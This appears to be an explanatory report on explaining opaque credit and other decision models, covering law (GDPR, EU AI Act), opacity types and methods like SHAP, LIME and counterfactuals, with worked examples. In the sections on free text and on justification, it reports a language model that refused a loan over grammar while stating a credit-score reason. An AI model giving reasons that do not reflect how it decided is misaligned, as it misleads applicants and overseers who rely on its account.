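# Explaining Opaque Models in Consequential Decisions: What Law and Governance Require

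## Opaque models and the decisions they make about people

Banks, insurers, employers, hospitals and public authorities use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a hospital bed or a welfare payment. A predictive model is a procedure, derived from records of past cases, that uses facts about a new case to estimate something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Some models fit on a sheet of paper, while others contain billions of numbers or belong to companies that keep them secret. An *opaque model* is one that people cannot follow from input to output, because it is secret, too complex, or both. An *interpretable model* is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly. The *affected person* is the person an organisation makes a decision about. Much of the law and research on this subject concerns what that person, or someone acting for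 them, can find out about the reasons for the decision.

### From data to score to decision

Consumer credit is the classic case. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), credit scoring began in the late 1950s in the credit departments of large retail stores and finance companies. Under the older method, loan officers judged each application from experience, often by checking it against a series of requirements. An applicant who failed one, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, could be denied the loan regardless of the rest of the file. In a scoring model, strong parts of an application can offset weak ones.

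To build a credit scoring model, an analyst gathers past accounts and sorts them into "goods", which the borrowers repaid as agreed, and "bads", which they did not. The normal minimum is 1,000 goods, 1,000 bads and about 750 rejected applicants, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a manual for American bank examiners from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), one of the country's bank supervisors. The chapter's pages date from March 2007. The analyst has to make assumptions about the rejected applicants because nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

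Out of hundreds of possible predictors the analyst keeps the few that best separate goods from bads, typically eight to fifteen by the Federal Reserve's account. The analyst divides each into ranges and fits an equation, usually a logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability that the account turns out good, each x is 1 if the applicant falls in a particular range and 0 otherwise, and each b is a weight estimated from the past accounts. The analyst then rescales the weights into points. Because the right-hand side is a plain sum, a given answer earns the same points for everyone, whatever else is in the file. Large commercial scores are slightly more complicated because they use separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers. The classic version of FICO, the most widely used American credit score, has ten.

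A score ranks people by risk, which is useful information, but it can't establish what any one person will do. The Federal Reserve reports an analysis by Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, of how many new accounts later ran into serious trouble, such as a payment ninety days late or a bankruptcy. About 40 percent did among people who scored below 520, compared with under 1 percent among those who scored 760 or above. Most of the lowest scorers' accounts therefore had no such trouble, and a lender who refuses all of these people refuses many who would have paid.

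Lenders turn scores into decisions by setting a threshold, called a cut-off. A bank lends to applicants who score at or above it and refuses those below, though some banks have a person review a band of scores. The FDIC treats choosing the cut-off as a commercial decision, in which managers weigh the revenue from approving more people against the extra losses. Because each lender picks its own cut-off, the same score can get an applicant a loan at one bank and a refusal at another. A bank can also raise its cut-off and refuse people it would have accepted last month, without changing the model. A full explanation of a refusal has to cover both how the applicant got the score and why the lender chose that cut-off.

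### One application, three models

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026) includes a loan application simple enough for any kind of model to assess. The applicant wants an unsecured loan of $10,000 over 36 months. They have held a full-time job for three years, earn $50,000 a year, and pay $500 a month on existing debts. They have a credit score of 680, $5,000 in savings, and no late payments in the past five years.

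A points scorecard for this applicant might look as follows. The numbers are invented, but the form is the ordinary one.

| Characteristic | Points available | This applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 10; 1 to 4 years: 25; 5 years or more: 40 | 3 years | 25 |
| Debt payments as share of income | over 40%: 0; 20 to 40%: 30; under 20%: 55 | 12% | 55 |
| Late payments in five years | two or more: 0; one: 35; none: 80 | none | 80 |
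| Savings | under $1,000: 5; $1,000 to $9,999: 20; $10,000 or more: 35 | $5,000 | 20 |
| Credit bureau score | under 620: 0; 620 to 699: 40; 700 or more: 70 | 680 | 40 |
| **Total** | | | **220** |

Suppose the cut-off is 210, and scores from 190 to 209 go to a loan officer. The applicant gets the loan. If they had changed jobs six months ago, they would have scored 205 and gone to the loan officer. One late payment would have lowered their score to 175, and they would have been refused. Anyone with the table can work this out by hand and can also challenge it, for instance by asking why a job change should lower the score by 15 points. The exception is the bureau score in the last row, which comes from another company's model. The FDIC notes that the details of such scores are mostly confidential, so an inspector can see how many points a bureau score of 680 earns but not how the 680 was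 calculated.

An ensemble of decision trees combines many flow charts of yes-or-no questions. In one tree, the first question might be whether the bureau score is above 650 and, if it is, the next might be whether the applicant has held their job for more than two years. Each path ends at a leaf, which contains a number. In one common design, the training program builds the trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, and the applicant's score is the sum of the numbers at the leaves they reach. With 500 trees, each six questions deep, the model has up to 32,000 leaves, and scoring a single application takes up to 3,000 comparisons.

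An inspector who has the file can check every one of those comparisons. They can run the application again and get the same score, or change the job tenure and see how the score changes. But they cannot state the model's rule about job tenure, because it has no single rule. The effect of another year in the job depends on which branches the applicant's other answers led to in each of the 500 trees, so it may help one applicant and make no difference to another.

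The third model is a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. In the 2026 study, the researchers prompt the model to act as a credit evaluator at a bank, give it the facts above and ask only for a rating from 0 to 100. The model calculates its answer using an enormous number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, though it looks more legible than the trees because an inspector can read the prompt and the answer in plain English. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested ten language models on loan approval, the largest with 70 billion parameters. A rating of 70 has no known relation to the odds of default unless someone has checked the ratings against real repayments.

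Free text creates another difficulty because anything in it may affect the result. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes two loan applications with identical finances. A language model rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors, and the stated reason was a credit score too low to approve. It approved the one in flawless English, which had the same credit score. Grammar cannot change a scorecard's total because the scorecard has no row for it. A language model has no list of rows to check, so an inspector would have to think of grammar and test for it.

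Language models are gradually coming into use in this work. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), which came out of an internship at Erste Bank, covers the narrower task of checking applications against the bank's lending guidelines. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes a simple design in which one model decides an application from its text and a fixed policy guide, and warns that it may miss violations when the decisive fact must be inferred. British financial firms seem wary of handing over decisions entirely. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two bodies' findings, states that 80 percent of respondents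 had deployed AI agents and 2 percent had given them a high degree of autonomy.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm: its owner conceals it, they lack the technical skill to read it, or it is too complex for anyone to follow. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an essay on AI in medicine, quotes her description of the third as a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The distinction is useful because a remedy for one kind of opacity may not work for another.

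An organisation that keeps its model secret could choose to disclose it. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) examines the two usual defences of secrecy, which are that disclosure would expose trade secrets and that people would game the system. New York City has used both to justify withholding details of the algorithm that assigns children to schools. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold together. The model must rely on imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know, people must be able to change the disclosed characteristics, the change must be worth the effort and expense, and it must improve their result without making them more deserving of it. In the scorecard above, savings might meet all four conditions, since an applicant could borrow $5,000 from a relative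 for a week, but five years of punctual payments would not.

The trade-secret defence rests on the need to reward innovation, and Cofone and Strandburg find it weak where a public authority has already paid for a custom-built system. The remedy for secrecy is a duty to disclose, but not all disclosure has to be public. A company can show only an auditor the parts that applicants might exploit.

People who lack the skill to understand a model need a different remedy. Most loan applicants would learn nothing from the file of 500 trees. In *The Tyranny of Data?*, Lepri, Staiano and colleagues (2016) propose better education in computational thinking and independent experts who can advise the people affected. For someone refused a loan this week, expert advice is the more realistic option.

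Neither disclosure nor expertise removes the third kind of opacity, because even experts with access to the model cannot follow it. Lepri and colleagues recommend using models that people can interpret, though they concede that these might be less accurate. Whether the law should require such models for serious decisions is disputed. The other response is to keep the complex model and use a separate method to explain its outputs afterwards.

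Simplicity and openness do not always go together in a model. A commercial credit score may be a simple sum of points that the company keeps secret. Several of the language models in *Accept or Deny?* are free to download, but nobody can follow how they work. A disclosure law would let people understand such a credit score but would make little difference for the language models.

In practice, the kinds of opacity also occur together. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) extends Burrell's scheme from the model to the data and the surrounding procedure, any of which an organisation may conceal and an outsider may fail to understand. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies the idea to regulators, who can lose sight of what they oversee because there is so much of it, a problem that simplifying any single model would not solve. Its example is the American Food and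 Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to keep track of.

### Consequential decisions and the parties to them

A *consequential decision* is one that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, whatever technology is used to make it. A poor film recommendation does not qualify. In credit, the standard example is the refusal of a loan. In employment, Cofone and Strandburg cite a program Amazon developed to screen CVs, which systematically disadvantaged women. In public benefits, an office might score claimants for the likelihood of fraud and stop payments to those above a threshold, which can leave a household without rent money while the office investigates.

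The health-care example is less clear-cut. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system under development for intensive-care units. When a unit is full and new patients need beds, a coordinator must choose who can move to another ward. The system predicts how much longer each patient will need to stay, but the coordinator always makes the decision. That decision is still consequential, and a wrong prediction that the coordinator trusts could do as much harm as a wrong automated decision.

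The EU's AI Act, a product-safety law for AI systems, names two of the parties that recur in these cases. The *provider* develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds its own scorecard is both. Another party is the affected person, who may never learn that a model was involved. The deployer also employs the clinician or loan officer who works with the output, and who may understand the system no better than the patient or applicant does. Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act concentrates on providers and deployers and contains little that directly addresses the needs of these employees.

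When one company provides a model and another deploys it, the deployer may not understand how it works. A bank in that position will struggle to explain a refusal. The FDIC observes that vendors are sometimes unwilling to share key formulas, assumptions or code, and provide an independent party's test report instead. The British survey suggests that deployers often lack a full understanding of newer systems too. According to 凤凰网, third parties supply 53 percent of the AI systems that respondents consider most important, yet only 24 percent of firms said they understood those systems in depth, and 81 percent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances of safety. About 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution.

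The fourth party is the *supervisor*, a public body that oversees a class of firms or products. Supervisors usually review a firm's own checks instead of doing the checks themselves. FDIC examiners, for example, test whether a bank has properly carried out *model validation*, the independent checking that a model is sound and performs well enough for its use. The fifth is the *court*, which becomes involved when a dispute reaches it and may be able to order an organisation to disclose information it would rather keep secret.

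### Chronology

- **1970:** The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which took effect on 25 April 1971, according to the compliance manual of the FDIC (2011).
- **1974:** Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which it amended in 1976.
- **1995:** The European Union adopted the Data Protection Directive.
- **2003:** The Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act became American law on 4 December, the date given in the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Scores*.
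- **2016:** The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 27 April.
- **2018:** The GDPR began to apply on 25 May.
- **2024:** The EU AI Act entered into force in August.

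## How explaining a model differs from explaining a decision

When a bank refuses a loan because of a model's score, the applicant, the bank's staff, its regulator or a judge may ask for an explanation. An engineer will usually describe how the model turned the application into a score, while a lawyer will usually look for the grounds that entitled the bank to refuse. A bank can have either explanation without the other.

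### Two tests of success

*Technical explainability* is the ability to give a true account of how a model's inputs produced its output. Such an account succeeds if it is *faithful*, meaning that it matches what the model did. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) specify that a faithful account includes only the inputs that influenced the output, omits only those that did not, and covers the model's full rationale. Faithfulness does not depend on whether the model behaved well, so an explanation that correctly shows a model discriminating is still faithful.

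*Governance explainability* is the ability to give a particular person or body the account it needs to supervise, justify, contest or correct a decision. It succeeds if that audience can do its job with the account, so nobody can apply the test without first naming the audience. Asghari, Birner and colleagues (2022) accordingly begin their advice on explaining automated decisions by asking who needs to understand what. For a refused loan, the main audiences might be these:

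| Audience | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why did this application get this score, and is there a bug? | A faithful trace of the calculation, with the code and data to rerun it |
| Validator | Is the model sound, and does it perform well enough for this use? | Results on cases outside the training data, the model's assumptions and its known weaknesses |
| Supervisor | Does the bank control the risks of its models? | Records of who approved and checked the model, what they found and what the bank then changed |
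| Court | Did the bank have lawful grounds for this refusal? | The facts and the rule behind the refusal, with evidence that the bank really applied that rule |
| Affected person | Is the decision wrong, and what can I do about it? | The main reasons in plain words, the facts the bank holds about them, and a contact who can change the result |

The AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. As Sovrano and colleagues summarise, providers must write detailed technical documentation and give deployers instructions for interpreting the outputs. Deployers must in many cases give affected people "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A firm could have excellent technical documentation but no explanation suitable for an applicant.

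Even a true account can mislead if it goes to the wrong audience. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight across all cases, while credit history decides one particular case. A supervisor may want the overall figure, but the applicant in that case would probably read it and blame their income rather than their credit history.

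### Four things "why?" can mean

Suppose the scorecard applicant from the earlier example is refused this time because of one late payment. When they ask why, they could be asking any of four questions.

**What caused this output?** Technical explainability answers only this question. For example, the answer might be that a late payment lowered an applicant's score by 45 points, which put it below the cut-off.

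The bank's reasons for thinking this model was fit for use depend on how well its scores separated good accounts from bad ones among borrowers the analyst had not used to build it, and on whether those borrowers resemble today's applicants. The scorecard contains none of this information. A model built on loans from a boom might add up its points perfectly and still predict poorly in a recession.

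**What makes the rule acceptable?** Evidence that late payments predict default is relevant, but it isn't enough to show that the bank may count them so heavily. A postcode might predict default just as well and still be an unacceptable ground for refusal, for instance because it is a proxy for ethnicity. An answer to this question is a *justification*, which gives reasons why a decision is right or lawful rather than describing what caused it.

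The applicant needs to find someone with the authority to change the result. If one company supplied the model, another supplied the bureau score and the bank chose the cut-off, each can say the others are responsible. Describing the calculation will not fix this, because the problem is how the organisations have divided responsibility.

People often answer the causal question as though that also answered the others. Górski mentions the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against families and the authorities relied on the results because "computer said so".

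### Three invented letters

Suppose that a bank refuses an applicant and sends her one of three letters.

In the first version, the bank uses a neural network and encloses all 200,000 of its weights, along with the code to run it. This account is about as faithful as possible, since it is the model itself. But she can't learn from it which facts counted against her or whether she has grounds to complain. Górski argues that even source code, weights and training data together would not give a consumer knowledge they could act on, and that seems right for nearly all consumers. The bank's validator, who has a computer and test data, could do a great deal with the same file.

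In the second version, the bank writes that her income is too low, but the network actually lowered her score for spelling mistakes in a text box and would have refused her even at twice the income. The letter is easy to understand, and she would probably rate it highly in a survey. Yet she may spend a year finding better-paid work, only for the bank to refuse her again. If she complains, she will argue about her income, not the spelling. Governance explainability therefore requires explanations to be true as well as clear. The bank can leave a lot out of the letter, but what it includes must be faithful to how the network reached its decision.

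In the third version, the bank uses a points scorecard and sends her a copy with her points marked. One row deducts 60 points from anyone born abroad. This explanation is faithful, and she can take it to a lawyer, so it passes both tests. But it doesn't justify the refusal, and it makes it much easier to challenge. A bank with a rule like this has an obvious motive to send the letter about income instead.

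### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

The flaw in the birthplace rule is obvious, but many of the patterns that machine learning finds are harder to judge. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) explains why by distinguishing *inscrutable* models from *non-intuitive* ones. A model is inscrutable when its rules are too many and too complex for people to grasp. It is non-intuitive when people cannot understand why its rules are what they are. These properties often occur together, but either can occur alone.

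A scorecard might give 20 extra points to people who apply before noon. The rule is easy to understand and the arithmetic is simple, but nobody can tell from the scorecard whether the rule reflects careful planning, penalises people who work night shifts, or is an accident of the data.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people need a sensible description of an inscrutable model's rules, but for a non-intuitive model they need an explanation of why those rules are there. The law and the technical methods of the time, they say, concentrated almost entirely on inscrutability. The lack of an explanation is easy to miss because intuition usually supplies one. People readily accept that late payments lowered a score because they already have ideas about people who pay late, but they have no such ideas about a factor like the time of day. Machine learning is valuable to lenders partly because it finds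 relationships that nobody would have guessed, so intuition tends to fail where the method is most useful.

They propose explaining how the model was developed as well as the model itself. This could help because predictors that passed a test by chance look exactly like genuine ones on the finished scorecard. Suppose an analyst tries 300 predictors that have no real connection with repayment, and keeps any that pass a statistical test with a 5 percent false alarm rate. On average, 15 will pass. The development record could show how many predictors the analyst tried, whether the morning effect held up on fresh data, and whether anyone asked what it might be standing in for.

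The firm under challenge usually writes such records, and a note that someone considered a rule doesn't prove that they were right to keep it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue that even when people do have a sound intuition and an explanation clashes with it, the clash reveals an error somewhere near the applicant's case, which is not enough to overturn the decision itself.

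### Górski's case for justification

Górski goes further and opposes technical explanation as the standard for what firms owe consumers. Górski argues that researchers built explanation methods to help developers understand and improve their models, while consumers need knowledge that lets them protect their interests. Neither the raw output of an explanation method nor a bare notice that the bank used AI gives them that. Górski therefore wants courts and regulators to read the right to an explanation broadly, so that it includes a legal justification. Otherwise firms can comply on paper while telling people nothing useful, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

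Much of the argument relies on an analogy with judges. Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery* (how someone arrived at a conclusion) from the *context of justification* (the reasons they can give for it). People expect a judge to give the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them to the result, not to report their mood or which neurons fired. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on an outside credit score.

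To justify its decision to the applicant with the late payment, the bank might give the date and amount of the missed payment, the lending policy that makes it relevant, the reasons for that policy, and instructions for disputing the record. This is more useful to the applicant than a table of weights, and it addresses whether the policy is acceptable, which a technical account does not.

But Górski's own examples suggest that consumers sometimes need the technical account too. In one, an explanation attributes 40 percent of a rejection to the applicant's being 55. The applicant can't change their age, but Górski notes that they could use evidence that a model discriminates by age in legal proceedings. A bank writing its own justification would be unlikely to include that evidence.

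The best objection is that a justification can be invented afterwards if it doesn't have to reflect how the model actually works. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the language model's stated reason for refusing the ungrammatical loan application was the credit score. That can't be what decided the case, because the model approved an applicant with the same score. Yet the reason would look sound in a bank's letter, since the figure is correct and a credit score is a lawful and relevant consideration. With dozens of facts in every file, staff could find an acceptable reason for almost any refusal.

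Judges can also rationalise, but their reasons are subject to checks that don't apply to a bank's letter. A judge who finds that the reasons are incoherent can still change the result, and an appeal court can compare the reasons with the evidence. The bank writes its letter after the score is produced, and nothing in the letter can change the score.

Górski recognizes part of the problem. Górski suggests that a language model could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical methods, but concedes that these might only seem convincing and that such models make things up. The proposed safeguard is a layer of logical rules that express how the scoring system works, but someone would still have to check that the rules are faithful to the system. The argument therefore best supports asking a bank both to have good reasons and to have acted on them. An inspector could test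 whether the bank acted on a stated reason by changing that factor and rerunning the model, or by looking for approved applicants to whom the same reason applies. Alternatively, a loan officer with real power to approve the loan could decide the case afresh on the stated grounds, though the bank would then lose much of the time the model saved.

Some researchers prefer to build the reasons into the system. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, favour computational argumentation, in which a program constructs arguments for and against a result and works out which prevail. It can represent a precedent as one rule that favours the plaintiff, one that favours the defendant, and a third that determines which takes priority. If such a program makes the decision, its arguments are also the cause, which largely answers the objection that an explanation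 may not give the actual cause. That objection still applies if a firm merely adds the program on top of a neural network. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real judicial settings among the work still to do.

*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal and machine reasoning are so mismatched that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading. The birthplace example suggests that this is too sweeping, since a faithful account of a simple model can give a lawyer what they need. The argument is more persuasive for models that nobody can follow.

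### What legal experts made of technical explanations

Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explaining models aims to help people assess whether an automated decision is justified. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts whether current methods achieve this. They contacted about thirty specialists in European data protection law and automated decisions, received nine valid questionnaires, and held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

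The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal consultant. The imaginary bank used a random forest, a type of tree ensemble, to predict credit risk. The researchers trained it on real German credit data, and it classified about 82 percent of cases correctly. Each expert considered two refused customers, one whom the model had rightly marked as high-risk and one whom it had wrongly marked. They saw three explanations for each customer from a set of four:

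- a chart of how much each input mattered on average across all customers, which every expert saw
- a *feature attribution* for the individual customer, which gives each input a share of the output
- *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to be different for the decision to change
- a pair of if-then rules, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand, incomplete and poorly suited to exercising legal rights. The average chart did worst. The experts complained that it contained nothing about the individual customer, and one wrote that a user would need additional training to interpret it. Opinions on the other three were more mixed. A small majority thought the counterfactuals would help a customer contest the decision, but the experts considered them inadequate for checking whether the decision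 was lawful and fair. One remarked that a counterfactual "seems great to make a customer happy" but had not helped assess the risk of discrimination.

In two of the interviews, experts argued prominently for adding a justification to the explanation, so that the customer would learn why the decision was made as well as how. One said that most of the explanations lacked the arguments a person would want to make. These comments give Górski some support from people who had real examples in front of them. The experts also gave much the same answers whether or not the model had been right about the customer. This is a little worrying, because a wrongly refused customer is the one who most needs an explanation that exposes the error.

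The study is small, as State and colleagues acknowledge, and only four experts assessed the if-then rules. It also measured opinions, and no expert tried to use the explanations to overturn the wrongful refusal. No bank customers took part. A direct test of governance explainability would give people both right and wrong decisions and count how many of the wrong ones they got changed.

### Connecting the legal and technical literatures

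Lawyers and computer scientists both call for explainable AI, but they sometimes disagree about what explanations should enable people to do, according to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025). The paper proposes starting from the legal threats that users, in this case doctors, perceive.

Fresz, Brajovic and colleagues (2024) thought that the attention given to the AI Act had left other areas of law underexplored. They derived requirements for explanation methods from each of several fields of European and some German law, covering data protection, product safety and liability, and the fiduciary duties people owe when they manage someone else's affairs. Treating the fields separately makes sense because a manager who must show that relying on a model was prudent needs evidence of its general reliability, while someone suing over an injury needs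 to know what went wrong in that case.

Sovrano and colleagues try to score how well ten explanation methods meet the demands of the AI Act. They rate each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, decide which properties each provision demands, and combine the two. ChatGPT supplied the initial ratings, and the researchers then revised every one. They warn that a high score does not prove compliance. The score can help a firm choose between methods, but it measures properties of the explanation, not whether anyone can use it. The researchers leave out presentation, reasoning that legal requirements typically concern content and a reasonable level of clarity. Yet clarity was a problem for the experts in the explanation dialogues, several of whom asked for plain text to accompany or replace the charts.

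## Methods for explaining a model's output and their limits

A bank that cannot tell how its model reaches an output can apply a second method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*. The best-known methods are SHAP and LIME, which both produce feature attributions, and the search for counterfactuals. None of them requires access to the model's internals. They change the inputs, record how the output changes, and summarize the pattern in a few numbers or a sentence. Most of the difficulties come from this summarizing, and they appear even in a very small example.

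### One refused applicant, explained three ways

Suppose a bank uses a model to predict each applicant's risk of default and refuses anyone whose predicted risk is 0.20 or above. One applicant has a missed payment (M), a short credit history (H) and a low income (I), and the model predicts a risk of 0.34. To find out why, the bank runs the model on imaginary applicants who have some of her three problems and otherwise match a typical approved applicant.

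| Problems present | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | approve |
| M | 0.16 | approve |
| H | 0.12 | approve |
| I | 0.14 | approve |
| M and H | 0.26 | refuse |
| M and I | 0.22 | refuse |
| H and I | 0.16 | approve |
| M, H and I | 0.34 | refuse |

The problems raise the risk more in combination than they do separately. A missed payment alone adds 0.06 and a short history alone adds 0.02, but the two together add 0.16. So there is no obvious way to divide the full increase of 0.24 among the three problems.

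**SHAP** (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It starts with the typical approved applicant, adds the problems in the application being explained one at a time, and measures how much each raises the predicted risk. That amount depends on the order in which the problems are added, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

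| Order of adding | M adds | H adds | I adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, H, I | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| M, I, H | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| H, M, I | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| H, I, M | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| I, M, H | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| I, H, M | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| **Average** | **0.117** | **0.067** | **0.057** |

Before rounding, the averages sum to exactly 0.24. In general, the Shapley value of input j among n inputs is

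φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. Here v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For the missed payment, the formula gives ⅓ × 0.06 + ⅙ × 0.14 + ⅙ × 0.08 + ⅓ × 0.18 = 0.117.

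An exact answer takes only eight runs of the model for three inputs but more than a million for twenty, so software often tries a random sample of combinations and estimates the rest. Another option is to treat related inputs as one. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) sorts a credit file into six blocks, so an exact answer relative to one reference applicant takes 64 runs. Grouping makes the explanation less specific, however. If the block for revolving credit gets a large share, the bank can't tell whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

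**LIME** (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, makes many altered copies of the applicant, scores them with the opaque model, and fits a simple linear model to the scores. Copies that resemble the real applicant count for more. In the notation of Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, the method chooses the simple model g that minimises

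Σ π(x′) [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the applicant, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. The common sampling version of SHAP fits the same template, but takes its weights from game theory, while LIME's are rules of thumb.

A simplified version of LIME can use the eight rows of the first table as the copies and halve a copy's weight for each problem removed. The best-fitting linear model then has coefficients of 0.136 for M, 0.082 for H and 0.062 for I. These sum to 0.28 rather than to the gap, because LIME does not require the two to match. If every copy counts equally, the coefficients become 0.115, 0.065 and 0.055. The ranking stays the same here, but the bank could have sent the applicant either set of numbers.

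A **counterfactual** search looks for a small change that reverses the decision. Without the missed payment, the applicant's risk would be 0.16, and the bank would approve the loan. A longer credit history alone would leave her risk at 0.22, and a higher income alone would leave it at 0.26, so neither is enough. Both together would also bring it down to 0.16. She therefore has two counterfactual explanations, and both are true even though the second omits the missed payment. Which change is smaller depends on how the bank measures distance between applicants.

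Every method so far that ranks the problems puts the missed payment first, but the methods disagree about the second reason. SHAP and LIME both rank the short credit history second. Adding one problem at a time to the typical applicant gives 0.06 for the missed payment, 0.04 for income and 0.02 for credit history, which makes income the second reason. Removing one problem at a time from her actual application puts credit history second again. Each of these figures correctly describes a different comparison.

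The choice of reference matters as much as the choice of method. Suppose the bank compares her with a typical young approved applicant, who also has a short credit history. The starting risk is then 0.12, and credit history gets no share because the two applicants have it in common. The Shapley values become 0.16 for the missed payment and 0.06 for income, although the model and the applicant have not changed. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that shares that add up correctly do not show that the reference was appropriate.

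Lenders can use Shapley shares to choose the reasons they give in a refusal letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs one procedure, in which the lender groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, computes each factor's share against an approved reference, and names the factors with the largest shares. Any arbitrariness in the second-largest share therefore affects the reasons in the letter.

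### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common such conflicts are. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, of whom 22 routinely ran more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists cared mainly about whether the methods picked out the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same sign. They cared little about differences in the raw numbers, which they thought could not be compared between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

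The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, a sampling version of SHAP, and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes as each input changes. They used two tables of personal data, a collection of news articles and a set of photographs. One of the tables, COMPAS, holds the records of 4,937 American criminal defendants, with seven inputs each. When the methods explained a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the other table, which covers 1,000 German loan applicants with twenty inputs each. On the news articles, most pairs placed fewer than a tenth of their top eleven words in the same position. But LIME and SHAP agreed well on photographs when both worked with whole regions instead of single pixels, with a rank correlation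 of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

In a final study, 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, saw pairs of explanations for the same defendant and chose which to rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose SHAP in two-thirds of the pairs that included it. A third of their stated reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Relying on intuition is more worrying, because people will tend to choose an explanation that makes a model look sensible over one that shows it doing something strange.

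The paper's best-known figure is that 86 percent of practitioners had no principled way to resolve disagreements. This is suggestive at most, because it represents only 12 of the 14 participants who reported meeting the problem in their own work. The paper's measurements of the methods themselves are much firmer evidence.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce conflicts between explanation methods by training the model so that the methods agree more, to a degree the developer can adjust. This would help a bank avoid two conflicting charts, but agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is the right one for the applicant's purpose. In the worked example, SHAP and LIME already agree on a second reason that a simpler comparison reverses.

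Criteria for faithfulness disagree, just as explanations do, which complicates the more natural repair of testing each explanation for faithfulness and keeping the best one. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* shows that naming the factors with the largest Shapley shares is equivalent to maximising one particular faithfulness score. A lender who adopts that score will therefore find SHAP's reasons the most faithful available, but only because of the choice of score.

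### Running the same method twice

Even if a bank always uses the same method, it may get different explanations for the same decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network confidently classed as a bad risk. One run of SHAP highlighted, among other things, the amount of credit and existing credit lines. A second run on the same model and application highlighted savings, the current account and credit history. The method's random sampling alone can cause this difference. The paper warns that checks based on the size of the attributions can make explanations look stable even when the top-ranked inputs change.

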